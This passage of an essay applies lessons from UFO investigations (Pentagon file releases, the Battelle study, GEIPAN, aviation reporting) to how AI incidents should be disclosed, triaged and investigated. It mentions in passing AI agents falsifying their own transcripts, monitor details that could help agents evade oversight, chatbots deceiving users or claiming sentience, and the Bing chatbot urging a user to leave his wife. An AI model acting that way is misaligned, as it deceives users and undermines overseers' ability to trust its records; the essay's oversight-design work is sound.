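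The second volume, which Mellon says was originally due around June 2024, has still not appeared. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said on November 18, 2026, that she was still waiting for it and wanted AARO's director to explain why (Laslo, 2026, *AARO public UFO reporting tool “should go live soon”*). The delay may be because AARO has more records to read. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon seeks access to vast private UFO records collection*, reports that the office was trying in September to buy access to a private archive in New Mexico with hundreds of thousands of case files. The public has now waited about a year and a half for an official account of the planted stories.

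### Eight batches of files

President Trump ordered a much broader release in February 2026. The first batch, published on May 8, contained 162 photos, videos and documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Releases UFO Files for Americans to Decide What's Real* (2026). The Pentagon invited people to study the material and decide for themselves whether aliens are real. It had published eight batches by November 20 and has promised more.

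The files vary widely. ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) describes sightings from the 1950s and 1960s, more recent reports concentrated in the Middle East, and a 1969 NASA transcript in which Buzz Aldrin mentions a "possible laser" in space. The sixth batch, released in September, included documents on a military program that studied aerospace threats, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026). The seventh, released in October, included two federal agents' account of a matte-black triangle near a secure site, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of War Publishes Seventh Batch of UAP Records* (2026). The eighth had three videos and 40 documents. Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (2026) highlights a 1952 CIA briefing that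 mentions some 1,500 reports of flying saucers.

ABC News found entire pages blacked out in some of the files. Nobody seems to have calculated what share of the collection the government has withheld, and outsiders could not do so reliably because they don't know how many files it has yet to publish.

Missing context may be a bigger problem than missing words. The FBI made one image, which shows a huge bronze ellipsoid hanging in the air, by adding graphics based on witnesses' descriptions to a photograph of the place. Someone who comes across it on social media could easily take it for a photograph of a UFO. ABC News points out that the Pentagon has its best sensors near military operations, which could explain why many of the sightings were there. Without that context, readers might infer that something was watching the military. CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned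 underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026) describes another document, a contractor's plan for an underground vault to store "exotic material or tissue." The contractor was still looking for such material, so the plan does not show that it ever had any.

Some files include an analysis. *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (David, 2026) reproduces a slide on which AARO summarizes its preliminary work on a still-unresolved radar detection from 2023. Someone who doubts AARO can at least see what it considered.

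Even supporters of disclosure have been lukewarm about the contents. *'This is unprecedented'* (David, 2026) reports that Mike Gold, who served on NASA's UAP panel and now advises the Disclosure Foundation, defended the releases in August as unprecedented. But he acknowledged disappointment with the material and explained that officials had started with what they could publish immediately. According to California Insider, 57% of the *Epoch Times* readers who answered a survey in May agreed that the information raised more questions than it answered. More than 60% disagreed that the public had enough information to evaluate UFO claims for itself. The respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public, but they had presumably taken more interest in the files than most people.

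### Polls before and after

*Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (Gallup, 2026) provides the best comparison. In July 2026, about two months after the first release, 78% of Americans said the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling, up from 68% in 2019 and 71% in 1996. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults for the 2026 poll, with a margin of error of four points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise since 2019.

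These polls don't establish that the releases caused the rise. Gallup had last asked the question seven years earlier, and in between Congress held hearings on UAP, AARO published its history and the *Journal* revealed the planted stories. Belief may also have been rising before the releases began. In November 2025, YouGov found that 47% of Americans thought aliens had definitely or probably visited Earth. YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026) put the figure at 52% in April 2026, a month before the first batch, although a change that small could be chance.

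CBS News (2026) asked about the files directly in early June, in a survey of 2,023 adults.

| Effect on belief that alien life has visited Earth | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| The files and videos made it more likely | 29% |
| They made it less likely | 14% |
| No impact | 57% |

In the same survey, 84% said the government knew more than it was telling, but respondents had only two answers to choose from, so the figure is not comparable with Gallup's. Most respondents also had little to react to, since 59% had seen none of the videos and 43% had heard or read little about the release. People are also often bad at judging what changed their minds. Someone who already believed in alien visitors may answer "more likely" just to express that belief.

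The wording of the question makes a large difference. The Hill's *Nearly half of Americans think government is hiding evidence of UFOs* describes an earlier poll in which only 44% believed the government was hiding information. The government blacked out whole pages, so it clearly knows more than it says, and a person can believe that without suspecting anything extraordinary. In 2019, Gallup estimated that only about half of those who thought the government was withholding something believed it was covering up alien landings.

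The polls therefore show that people were still suspicious in the first months after the releases, but not whether they would have been more suspicious without the releases.

### What experiments have found

In an experiment published in 2016 as *Classified or Coverup?*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some people a document about TWA Flight 800 and withheld it from others. The plane exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. After four years, the NTSB concluded that vapor in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault, but some people still believe that a missile hit the plane.

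In two preregistered experiments, some participants read official-looking documents that contradicted the conspiracy theory. Others read the same text with black bars added, as if a censor had removed something, and a control group saw neither version. The bars hid none of the text the first group read, so any difference between those two groups had to come from the appearance of censorship.

People who read the unredacted documents believed the conspiracy theory less than the control group did. The version redacted with black bars reduced belief by less, or not at all. The effect was much the same whether or not people were generally inclined to believe in conspiracies. Redacted documents did not leave people more suspicious than no documents.

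This evidence is useful for anyone publishing AI transcripts, but it comes from one old conspiracy theory, and participants answered questions soon after reading. A famous AI company might provoke more suspicion than the NTSB, or readers might accept redactions more easily if they understood the reason. Black bars with labels such as "customer's name" or "unrepaired security hole" would be worth testing.

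Experiments on openness in general have had mixed results. In 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues reported three experiments in the Netherlands and three similar ones in South Korea. Giving people more information about government had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. In 2017, Maria Cucciniello and colleagues reviewed 177 studies of government transparency and found that it tended to increase public participation and reduce corruption, but was less effective at producing trust.

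In a 2014 paper, Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues asked participants to read about decisions at schools and judge whether the procedure was acceptable. In some versions the deliberations were open, and in others the decision makers met privately and then carefully explained their reasons. Participants usually found the procedure as acceptable with a good explanation afterward as with open deliberations. Open deliberations did better only when participants saw the decision makers deliberate in an almost ideal way, which real committees rarely do.

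None of these experiments tested whether people believe an investigation's findings, which is not quite the same as trusting a government or accepting a decision. Still, they give little reason to expect that publishing more pages will by itself make people much more likely to believe the findings. What people can learn from the pages, and whether anyone explains them, probably matters more.

### Raw files or organized evidence

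The NTSB's public docket is a good alternative to releasing files in bulk. For a major accident, it may contain hundreds of items, including photographs, maintenance records, radar data and interview transcripts, arranged by subject. The board then publishes a report with numbered findings. A pilots' union that doubts a finding about an engine can read the engine group's factual report, look at the photographs and argue about a particular broken part.

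The parties to an investigation and others with a direct interest can also formally ask the board to reconsider if they have new evidence or can show that a finding is wrong. In 2013, a group that included former investigators petitioned the board about Flight 800, arguing that radar data pointed to an explosion outside the plane. The board reviewed their evidence and rejected the petition in 2014 with a written explanation. That did not end the missile theory, but readers can compare the two sides' arguments about the same radar data, which they could not do if those pages were redacted.

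GEIPAN, the French space agency's UFO office, does something similar on a smaller scale. For each case it publishes online, it gives a summary and its conclusion, often with the investigator's report and the witnesses' statements. It removes the witnesses' names. It also publishes cases it could not explain, and has sometimes reopened old cases and changed its conclusion. A visitor interested in one sighting can read the whole argument in an afternoon.

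There is no good evidence that people trust GEIPAN or the NTSB because of how they publish. Both also investigate carefully and have little to hide, which may matter more. But publishing organized evidence makes mistakes easier to find and correct, which is a good reason to do it even if it persuades no skeptics.

Whoever organizes the evidence can leave out the awkward parts. A bulk release offers some protection, because someone may find a document whose importance the officials missed. Investigators can get much of the same benefit by publishing their findings with a complete index of the evidence, including items they withhold. An outsider could then see, for example, that they had obtained 40 interviews and cited only six.

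### Good reasons to withhold AI evidence

An AI company sometimes has to keep evidence private, and the reasons are not all equally good.

The best reason to withhold evidence is that readers could use it to repeat an attack. A transcript may contain stolen passwords that still work. It might also describe exactly what a monitoring system looks for, which would help people, and possibly other AI agents, evade it. Most of this danger passes with time. A company can change a password in minutes and repair most software within months, so it should rarely withhold such details forever.

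Personal data remains sensitive for much longer, and removing names is often not enough to protect people. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot conversations can be far more revealing than searches. Investigators should usually publish the agent's side of the conversation and paraphrase or leave out the words of people who were not involved.

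Trade secrets are the hardest category for outsiders to judge. A company has a fair claim to keep an expensive training method from its competitors, but that method may also have caused the incident. The law that governs the NTSB normally protects trade secrets, but it lets the board disclose one to protect public health and safety after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. An AI law could include the same exception. Information should never count as a trade secret just because it is embarrassing, and a company should have to explain why something as ordinary as the instructions it gave an agent would help a competitor.

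### Publishing in layers

Investigators could sort the evidence by who needs it and how long the danger from publishing it will last. Applied to an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the scheme might look like this:

| Evidence | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, systems involved, known harm and an index of the evidence | Everyone | Within days |
| The agents' instructions and a detailed chronology | Victims and the regulator | With the preliminary report |
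| Transcripts, without personal data or attack methods | Investigators | With the final report |
| Details of a security hole | Victims and the makers of the affected software | After the repair, or by a fixed date |
| Training methods, and the model itself | Cleared outside reviewers | Perhaps never, but the reviewers publish their conclusions |
| Private messages from bystanders | As few reviewers as possible | Never in a form that identifies anyone |

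The cleared reviewers have the most important job, because the public will depend on them for whatever it cannot see. The company would not choose them. They would sign confidentiality agreements and could not work for the company or its competitors for some period. They would need to run experiments on the model, not just read documents about it. They should also be free to say publicly that the withheld evidence contradicts the company's account, because if they could only agree or stay silent, readers would have no reason to give their agreement much weight.

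Someone outside the company also has to check the redactions. In METR's case, OpenAI made the cuts, and the investigators could only say whether the cuts mattered to their conclusions. Congress gave outsiders much more power over the records of President Kennedy's assassination. Under a 1992 law, a board of five private citizens examined what agencies wanted to withhold and could order its release, and only the president could overrule them. In 2023, the Senate passed a plan for a similar board for UAP records, but Congress dropped it from the final law. As Vincent describes, the law instead requires each agency to review its own files and send them to the National Archives.

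A redaction board for AI incidents could be small. The company would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason from a short list. The board would read the original, accept or reject the reason, and set a date to review the passage again. Instead of a black bar, the published version would show the reason and the approximate length of the missing passage. If the company appealed, the passage would stay hidden until a judge decided, but readers would know about the dispute.

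Publishing transcripts is difficult because there are so many of them. METR's investigators had far more than they could read, and a board would have the same problem. AI tools could first mark names, passwords and attack code, and people would then check every passage the report relies on, plus a random sample of the rest. Because the reviewers would miss some things, investigators should first release the transcripts that support the main findings and a random selection of others, then release more when outsiders ask for them.

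A company could also prove that it had not altered the evidence while others waited to see it. At the start of an investigation, it would publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one letter does. The hash reveals almost nothing about a long transcript. When reviewers or the public receive the file, they can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. This would reveal any edits made to the company's copy after the hash was published, but not whether an agent had falsified its transcript before the company copied it.

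## How should reports from witnesses be sorted?

Many investigations will begin with a report backed by weak evidence, such as a stranger's screenshot. Whoever receives these reports must decide which deserve a full investigation. Stricter screening keeps investigators from wasting time on hoaxes and misunderstandings, but unless the evidence improves, it also discards more true reports.

How much checking a report deserves depends on how serious the allegation is as well as how likely it is to be true. If someone claims that an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, an hour of checking is worthwhile even if the claim has only a 1% chance of being true. Sidhu and colleagues warn that AI has no standard scheme for classifying incidents, which makes it hard to compare triage across companies.

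UFO investigators have had to sort witness reports since the 1940s, and at first they paid close attention to the witness. According to AFOSI's *Project Blue Book Part 1 (UFO Reports)*, a history from the Air Force's investigative service, agents from 1949 collected information that included "an exhaustive examination of the observer's credibility." A study for the Air Force soon found that unreliable people did not produce most of the puzzling reports, which weakened one reason for focusing on credibility.

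### The best reports were the hardest to explain

The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization in Ohio, analyzed about 4,000 UFO sightings reported between 1947 and 1952. The study, *Special Report No. 14*, is dated May 1955, and the full text is online at the Project Blue Book Archive. The analysts rejected about 800 reports as too vague or contradictory, which left 3,201. After combining reports that seemed to describe the same thing, they counted 2,199 separate objects.

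Analysts gave each report one of four quality grades, based on the witness's experience, the consistency and completeness of the account, and the witness's apparent ability to report facts. One analyst then proposed an identification, and a second person studied the original report without starting from that answer. If the two agreed on an ordinary explanation, the case was closed. Nobody could label a report "unknown" until a group of four had considered it. If the group and its consultants still disagreed, the report was also labeled "unknown." A separate category held reports that lacked some essential fact but might well have had an ordinary cause.

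NOUFORS's *UFO studies research papers & books*, a page on a UFO website, gives the results by grade.

| Quality grade | Reports | Unexplained | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 308 | 108 (35.1%) | 12 (3.9%) |
| Good | 1,070 | 282 (26.4%) | 33 (3.1%) |
| Doubtful | 1,298 | 203 (15.6%) | 150 (11.6%) |
| Poor | 525 | 96 (18.3%) | 103 (19.6%) |

Excellent reports of these sightings were about twice as likely as poor ones to remain unexplained, so the unexplained cases did not come only from poor witnesses.

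This pattern doesn't show that the good witnesses saw something extraordinary. It comes partly from the categories, because a vague report could end up under "too little information" instead of "unknown." Without that category, 29% of the reports in the top two grades were unexplained, compared with 19% in the bottom two. The gap is smaller but still large.

The rest probably has more to do with detail. A careful witness supplies more details, and one wrong detail can rule out the right explanation. "A light in the sky" fits a planet, a plane or a balloon, but "a light that stopped, reversed and shot upward" fits none of them, even if the light was one of them and the witness misjudged its motion. In the Battelle study, all but about 40 of the 434 unexplained objects were unexplained only because of the maneuvers witnesses described.

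NOUFORS goes further and says there was less than a 1% chance that the unexplained objects were ordinary ones the analysts had failed to recognize. This misreads a statistical test. The analysts compared the explained and unexplained objects on six characteristics, such as color and shape, and found differences on five that were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same differences would appear if both groups contained ordinary objects in different proportions. Meteors, for example, are easy to recognize, so few would remain among the unexplained objects. When the analysts removed astronomical objects from the explained group, only the number of objects and their speed still differed so clearly, and people are very bad at judging speed by eye.

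Additional data did help explain some cases. The analysts re-examined 164 unexplained objects seen in daylight or near sunrise and sunset, this time knowing the sun's position. They found possible ordinary explanations for 57, including two mock suns, bright spots that ice crystals produce beside the sun. AARO similarly reports a direct correlation between the quality of the information on a case and investigators' ability to resolve it. This does not contradict the Battelle result, because a conscientious description can earn a high grade and still lack the measurements an investigator needs.

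The Battelle staff also noticed that reading a few reports tended to convince them that flying saucers were real and sinister, while reading many made them skeptical, and eventually so weary that they had to make an effort to stay objective. People who sort AI reports all day will probably change in similar ways. Supervisors could rotate the work and occasionally slip in reports whose explanations they already know.

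### Separate ratings for strangeness and credibility

Hynek, Blue Book's scientific adviser, proposed in a 1972 book that investigators rate each report separately for strangeness and "probability." The strangeness rating measured how many details resisted an ordinary explanation. The probability rating was a judgment of how likely it was that events had happened as the witnesses said, based on the witnesses' reliability, their number and the consistency of their stories. A report of a light moving across the night sky might be entirely credible but not strange, while a single person's story of a landed craft might be the reverse. Hynek wanted scientists to concentrate on cases that scored high on both.

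If each report gets only a single rating, a reviewer can easily dismiss one because it sounds absurd. In February 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people would have called that story ridiculous a month earlier. But Roose published the whole conversation, and other testers had similar experiences. Under Hynek's scheme, the report would have scored high on both strangeness and credibility and gone straight to an investigator.

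GEIPAN, the French space agency's UFO office, uses a similar idea as a working rule. GEIPAN's *A classification methodology consolidated over decades* explains that investigators look for the best ordinary explanation and rate how much strangeness remains, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also rate the consistency of the evidence, meaning how much reliable information they have. If the evidence is good enough, they accept the explanation when the remaining strangeness is below 0.5 and call the case unexplained when it is above 0.5. They put all other cases in a class for sightings they cannot work with.

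| Class | Meaning | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified, with the explanation almost proved | 870 | 27% |
| B | Probably identified | 1,250 | 38.8% |
| C | Not identified, for lack of data | 1,001 | 31% |
| D | Not identified after investigation | 102 | 3.2% |

These proportions come from GEIPAN's count of 3,224 published cases. The office divides class D into strange cases (D1) and very strange ones (D2). According to GEIPAN's *By Classification*, none of the 3,188 cases published as of February 2025 were in D2.

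Class C is the most useful category in this scheme. Investigators can put an astonishing story with little evidence there, rather than count it as a mystery, without accusing the witness of lying. They can then spend their time on possible D cases, for which they always visit the site and interview the witness.

Even a D classification can change. When GEIPAN re-examined old unexplained cases, it attributed a 1980 sighting in Alsace to Venus, a 1983 sighting in the Pyrenees to a reddish moon, and a 1989 sighting at a mountain lake to a foil balloon. Such revisions partly explain why the French share of unexplained cases is so much lower than Battelle's, since the Battelle analysts worked mostly from paper and had no chance to revise their findings decades later.

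### What AARO accepts and what becomes of it

AARO restricts who can report as well as what it investigates. It receives most sightings from the military, and civilian pilots' reports reach it through the FAA. A form on its website is for current or former government employees, service members and contractors who claim firsthand knowledge of a secret government UAP program. AARO had not opened a reporting tool for the general public by mid-November 2026.

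The office released its latest figures in July 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026), but they cover only the year to May 30, 2025. AARO received 319 reports, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*. It resolved 114 of them, all as ordinary things, including balloons, birds, drones, satellites, one rocket launch and one man with a jet pack. Three more were awaiting approval to close. It put 191 in an "active archive" for cases with too little data and sent nine to specialists. It also merged duplicate reports twice, which would account for the remaining two.

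Only about 3% of the reports therefore went to specialists, and about 60% went into the archive. The archive's share was almost the same a year earlier, at 444 of 757 reports, according to *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026). Brown also lists what AARO asks witnesses to supply: original, uncompressed images, the exact time and place, the camera's specifications and preferably data from more than one sensor. A screenshot of a chatbot has much the same weakness as a compressed video of a light, because both have lost information needed to check them.

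During the year, AARO began using three-dimensional modeling to work out when a witness could have seen sunlight glinting off a satellite. The method resolved 238 cases, most of them older reports that AARO could not have resolved if it had deleted them from its archive for lack of evidence. An AI reporting office should likewise keep weak reports, because a company may later disclose a fault that explains hundreds of them.

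AARO requested interviews with seven of the 262 people who used its form for claims about secret programs, and it judged the rest out of scope. A rule that limits the form to firsthand knowledge is easy to apply consistently, but it excludes people who heard something from a colleague, some of whom might have led an investigator to a real witness.

### What honest witnesses get wrong

Most mistaken reports come from sincere people, so checking for liars removes only a small part of the error. For example, someone who doesn't know the size of an object in the sky has almost no way to tell how far away it is, and therefore how fast it is moving. In the 1970s, the investigator Allan Hendry looked into 1,307 UFO reports. In about a tenth of those that turned out to be stars, planets and other objects in the sky, witnesses gave distances ranging from 200 feet to 125 miles.

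Witnesses may report details they expected to see but didn't. On March 3, 1968, debris from a Soviet spacecraft, Zond 4, burned up over the eastern United States in a string of glowing fragments. Some witnesses reported a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows. The astronomer William Hartmann, who analyzed the sighting for the Condon study, noted that these witnesses had joined separate lights into the outline of a single vehicle. He also suspected that the most excited witnesses were the most likely to send in long reports. If so, length and detail are poor guides to accuracy, which may help explain Battelle's table.

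Several people can make the same mistake. In a French case from 2016 that GEIPAN uses for teaching, four witnesses in two cars mistook a C-130 military transport plane for a flying saucer.

Witnesses also change one another's memories. In 2003, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues showed pairs of people videos of the same event from different angles, so each person saw some things the other could not. After the pairs talked, 71% of participants reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner. An interviewer's wording can have a similar effect. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who were asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles an hour on average, while those who heard "contacted" estimated about 32.

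A witness's initial confidence is useful evidence. John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded in 2017 that when the police run a fair lineup, witnesses who are highly confident in their first identification are usually right. Later confidence is much weaker evidence. In an experiment that Wells and Amy Bradfield published in 1998, everyone picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Those who were then told they had identified the suspect remembered being more certain and having a better view than the others did. Online praise and attention could do the same to someone who posts a shocking chatbot conversation.

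Most of this research concerns crimes, and a chatbot user often has a written record that a crime victim lacks. But people can misremember what they typed first, or what an agent did on their screen, in the same ways. A reporting form should therefore ask people for their own account, and how confident they are in it, before they see anyone else's report. It should ask open questions such as "What happened next?" rather than leading ones such as "When did the system start to deceive you?" It should also ask what they have already read about the incident and whom they have discussed it with.

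### Aviation's reporting system

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The FAA set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses, but soon realized that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. It therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation but did not regulate it, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports.

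At least two analysts, typically retired pilots or air traffic controllers, read each report. They look first for urgent hazards and can alert the FAA, an airline or whoever else can fix the problem. They group reports of the same event and choose some for fuller analysis, which may include a phone call to the reporter. The staff remove names and other identifying details before putting the account in a public database. They stamp the date on the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it as proof of filing.

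FAA rules bar the agency from using reports filed with NASA to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way. But it will normally waive the penalty if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. This gives pilots a reason to report promptly.

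NASA's UAP panel recommended in 2023 that commercial pilots report UAP through this system, which they already knew and trusted. The panel also suggested a smartphone app that would record images and sensor data from many observers at once. Pilots' reports alone would not have supplied the missing measurements. *U.S. UAP Research Faces Data Gaps as Department of War Releases Records* (EconoTimes, 2026) says this lack of measurements still limits what investigators can determine.

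The aviation system is a good model for receiving AI reports but not for counting incidents, because its reports are voluntary and mostly unverified. A rise in one kind of report may mean only that pilots have become more worried about that problem. An AI version would need a host that neither regulates AI companies nor depends on them for money. It would also have to protect people whom aviation's rules were not designed to cover. Users may have broken a company's terms of service to produce the behavior they are reporting, and outside researchers may fear losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to ban or sue researchers who test systems in good faith. Employees face other risks, including losing their jobs.

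### Reports from users, victims and researchers

Researchers, users and victims tend to send different evidence. A researcher may supply the model's version, the complete prompt and the results of 50 attempts. A user usually has one surprising conversation. A victim may never have used the system and may know only that a false police tip or a faked photograph exists. An office that rewarded technical detail would favor the researcher, even though the victim may be the only one harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when effects are spread across many people, the company may depend entirely on reports from those affected. Reviewers should therefore grade the seriousness of a claim before grading its evidence.

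Screenshots deserve little weight by themselves. Anyone can change the words on a web page in seconds with a browser's built-in tools, then take a screenshot that shows no sign of editing. A link to the conversation on the company's site is better evidence, because the text comes from the company's server. But the linked page may leave out the user's standing instructions to the chatbot, or facts the chatbot saved from earlier conversations.

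A screenshot can mislead by leaving out role-play instructions. For example, a user can tell a chatbot to act as a conscious machine held prisoner by its makers, then post only its plea for help. Reviewers should ask for the whole conversation, including custom instructions, then rerun it without the suspicious parts. If the plea disappears when the role-play instruction is removed, the model was doing what its user asked.

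Many people who report that a chatbot is conscious have not staged the conversation. In a 2026 study, Jared Moore and colleagues examined more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About a fifth of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These users were accurately reporting what they had read. A matching server log would confirm that the model produced the words, but not that they were true. The reviewer can leave the question of consciousness open and still investigate why the product kept making the claim and whether it harmed the user.

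Reports that a chatbot revealed a secret should also be sorted by whether the secret can be verified. Investigators can check a stranger's address, the company's confidential instructions or a password, and if it is real, there may have been a serious leak. If the secret is a plot that no record could confirm or refute, the model most likely made it up, and the report belongs in the archive unless the user seems to be in danger.

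### Large collections and their yields

In *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched posts on X for conversations in which an AI system appeared to deceive or disobey its user. It identified nearly 700 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts posted over about five months, or about four in every thousand. The researchers could not check the posts against company logs, so some of the incidents may be fakes or misunderstandings. They also could not see incidents that users did not post. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, but people were also using more agents and talking about them more.

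Complaints to government contain a lot of unrelated material too. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT. Most were about ordinary matters such as canceling a subscription, and only a handful described delusions or similar crises. A filter that searched only for the words "AI" and "harm" could easily have missed some of the crisis reports, because distressed people may not use those words.

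Reports also outnumber events. The 3,805 AI Incident Database reports used in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) described only 815 incidents. In one example, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said that 54 Amazon workers had received treatment, while another said that 24 had gone to the hospital. A hurried reviewer could have recorded two accidents. The database's editors match reports to incidents by hand, so Russo and colleagues built a tool that ranks existing incidents by similarity to a new report. Using the full description instead of just the headline improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. A tool like this can suggest matches, but a person should confirm them, because two users may describe similar failures that happened separately.

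### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, an office receives 10,000 reports in a year, and 100 of them (1%) describe real incidents. A quick screen catches 90% of the real reports but also passes 5% of the 9,900 false ones.

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Passed by the screen | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Rejected by the screen | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

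The screen removes 94% of the reports, but only 90 of the 585 that remain, or about 15%, are real. False reports are so common at the start that even a small error rate lets through more of them than there are real ones. The office would be wrong about most of the 585 if it announced them all as "credible incidents."

Now suppose an independent examiner compares the 585 surviving reports with the company's server logs, and a real report is 20 times more likely to match than a false one. A false report can still match if, for example, the words are genuine but the user left out a role-play instruction. Before this check, the odds that a report is real are 90 to 495, or about 0.18 to 1. A match multiplies those odds by 20, to about 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 78%. That is high enough to justify a full investigation but not a public accusation.

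The value of the check depends on who does it and how soon. A company that matches its own logs has a reason to overlook embarrassing conversations, and agents have occasionally falsified the transcripts themselves. Speed matters because companies do not keep everything. OpenAI, for example, normally removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. If a model runs on the user's own computer, the company may have no log at all.

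The office should therefore not close a case just because the examiner finds no match. Suppose that 80% of the real reports match, along with 4% of the false ones. The examiner would confirm 72 real incidents and find no match for 18 others. Those 18 would be among 493 unmatched reports, so almost 4% of the unmatched reports would be real. That is well above the 1% in the original pile, so the office should keep all 493 on file.

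The office also needs to know how many real reports its screen rejects. Reading a random sample of rejected reports would reveal little, because only about one in 940 is real, and a reviewer who read 500 would more likely than not find none. It would be more efficient to add copies of confirmed past reports, with the details changed, to the incoming reports and count how many the screen rejects. The office should publish that miss rate along with its number of confirmed incidents.

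### Witnesses who share a source

A second witness can add a great deal, but only if their report does not depend on the first. The report in the earlier example, which passed the screen, has a 15% chance of being real. If a statement from a separate witness is five times as likely when the incident happened as when it did not, one such statement raises the probability to about 48%, a second to 82% and a third to 96%.

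Now suppose the second and third people had only read the first person's post and repeated it. They would have done so whether or not it was true, so their statements are no more likely if the incident happened. Each statement multiplies the odds by one, so the probability stays at 48% however many people repeat the post. Real witnesses are often between these two cases. Someone who saw the event but also read the post adds some information, though less than a witness who hadn't read it.

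Investigators call the extreme case circular reporting, in which a claim passes through several people or publications and comes back looking like independent confirmation. AARO concluded that the belief in a hidden alien technology program came largely from a group of people repeating such claims to one another. None of the people it interviewed had firsthand knowledge of the programs they described. Counting them as 30 witnesses would have been a serious mistake, but tracing what each had heard and from whom was still worthwhile.

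If ten strangers independently report that a chatbot told them the same secret, their reports are good evidence that the chatbot tends to say it. But they count as only one source for the secret itself, because all ten people heard it from the same model, which may be repeating a story from its training data. If a thousand people get the same behavior from a prompt they saw online, their reports show that the prompt works, but not that the behavior arises in ordinary use.

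Reviewers should record where each report came from, including the earliest post about the incident that the witness had seen, and group reports by source before counting them. Time stamps help because a conversation that took place before the story spread could not have been copied from it. A server log that predates the first post would be stronger evidence than screenshots that came after it, however many there are.

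## How should insiders who report problems be treated?

A server log can prove that a model produced certain words, but an insider may be the only source of evidence about why a manager let it keep running. When OpenAI's staff let the hacking exercises continue after the June alert, for example, only the people involved knew whether anyone objected.

Insiders are also unusually hard to assess. Secrecy rules or confidentiality agreements may stop them from showing their evidence. They may be repeating what colleagues told them, and an impressive job title can make this sound like firsthand knowledge. Some have a grievance against their employer, occasionally because it punished them for speaking up.

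### What David Grusch saw and what he was told

David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, represented the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, on a Pentagon UAP task force that preceded AARO. In June 2023 he said publicly that the government was hiding a program to recover and copy craft of "non-human" origin. The next month he testified under oath to a House subcommittee.

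Grusch told the subcommittee that he had learned of the program by interviewing more than 40 witnesses over four years, and that many had shared photographs, official documents or classified testimony. Officials had refused him access to the program itself. When a congressman asked whether he had seen the craft, Grusch said he could answer only in a closed session. He said he had not seen any bodies. His most sensational public claims were therefore secondhand, but he had firsthand knowledge of whom he had interviewed, what access officials had refused him, and how his superiors had treated him after he complained.

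In 2022 Grusch had filed a complaint with the inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog. He alleged that officials had withheld information from Congress and retaliated against him for reporting it. According to the law firm that represented him, the inspector general found the allegation of withholding "credible and urgent." The law gives the inspector general only 14 days to decide whether such a complaint appears credible, which is far too little time to search for a secret program. The firm also said the complaint had not covered the specifics of what Grusch later described in public. Many people still took the finding as official support for the existence of alien craft.

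The inspector general briefed House members in a classified session in January 2024. The Debrief's *Pentagon UAP Report Says No Evidence U.S. Has Collected Exotic Technology* reports that some of them left with more questions than answers. One member, Jared Moskowitz, wrote afterward that many of Grusch's claims had merit but did not say which ones.

AARO published its history that March without having interviewed Grusch. Sean Kirkpatrick, who directed the office until December 2023, said it had invited Grusch four or five times. Grusch replied on television that he had received no calls or emails. He had also testified that he told Kirkpatrick about his concerns in April 2022, before AARO existed, and never heard back. Kirkpatrick recalled that they had last spoken about five years earlier, on another subject. Records The Black Vault later obtained indicate that the two sides corresponded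 in November 2023 about an interview, and that Grusch declined because he doubted that AARO was authorized to hear what he knew.

A Pentagon spokesperson told The Debrief that AARO was legally allowed to receive UAP information at any classification level. That probably answers the legal question, but Grusch's caution is understandable, because a person who reveals a secret to the wrong office can go to prison. Kirkpatrick had agreed at a Senate hearing in April 2023 that more legal authority would help his office.

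An interview might well have been productive. Another AARO witness had personally seen a craft with strange characteristics and gave a fairly precise time and place. AARO matched the account to a test of a secret American aircraft or similar platform at the same facility.

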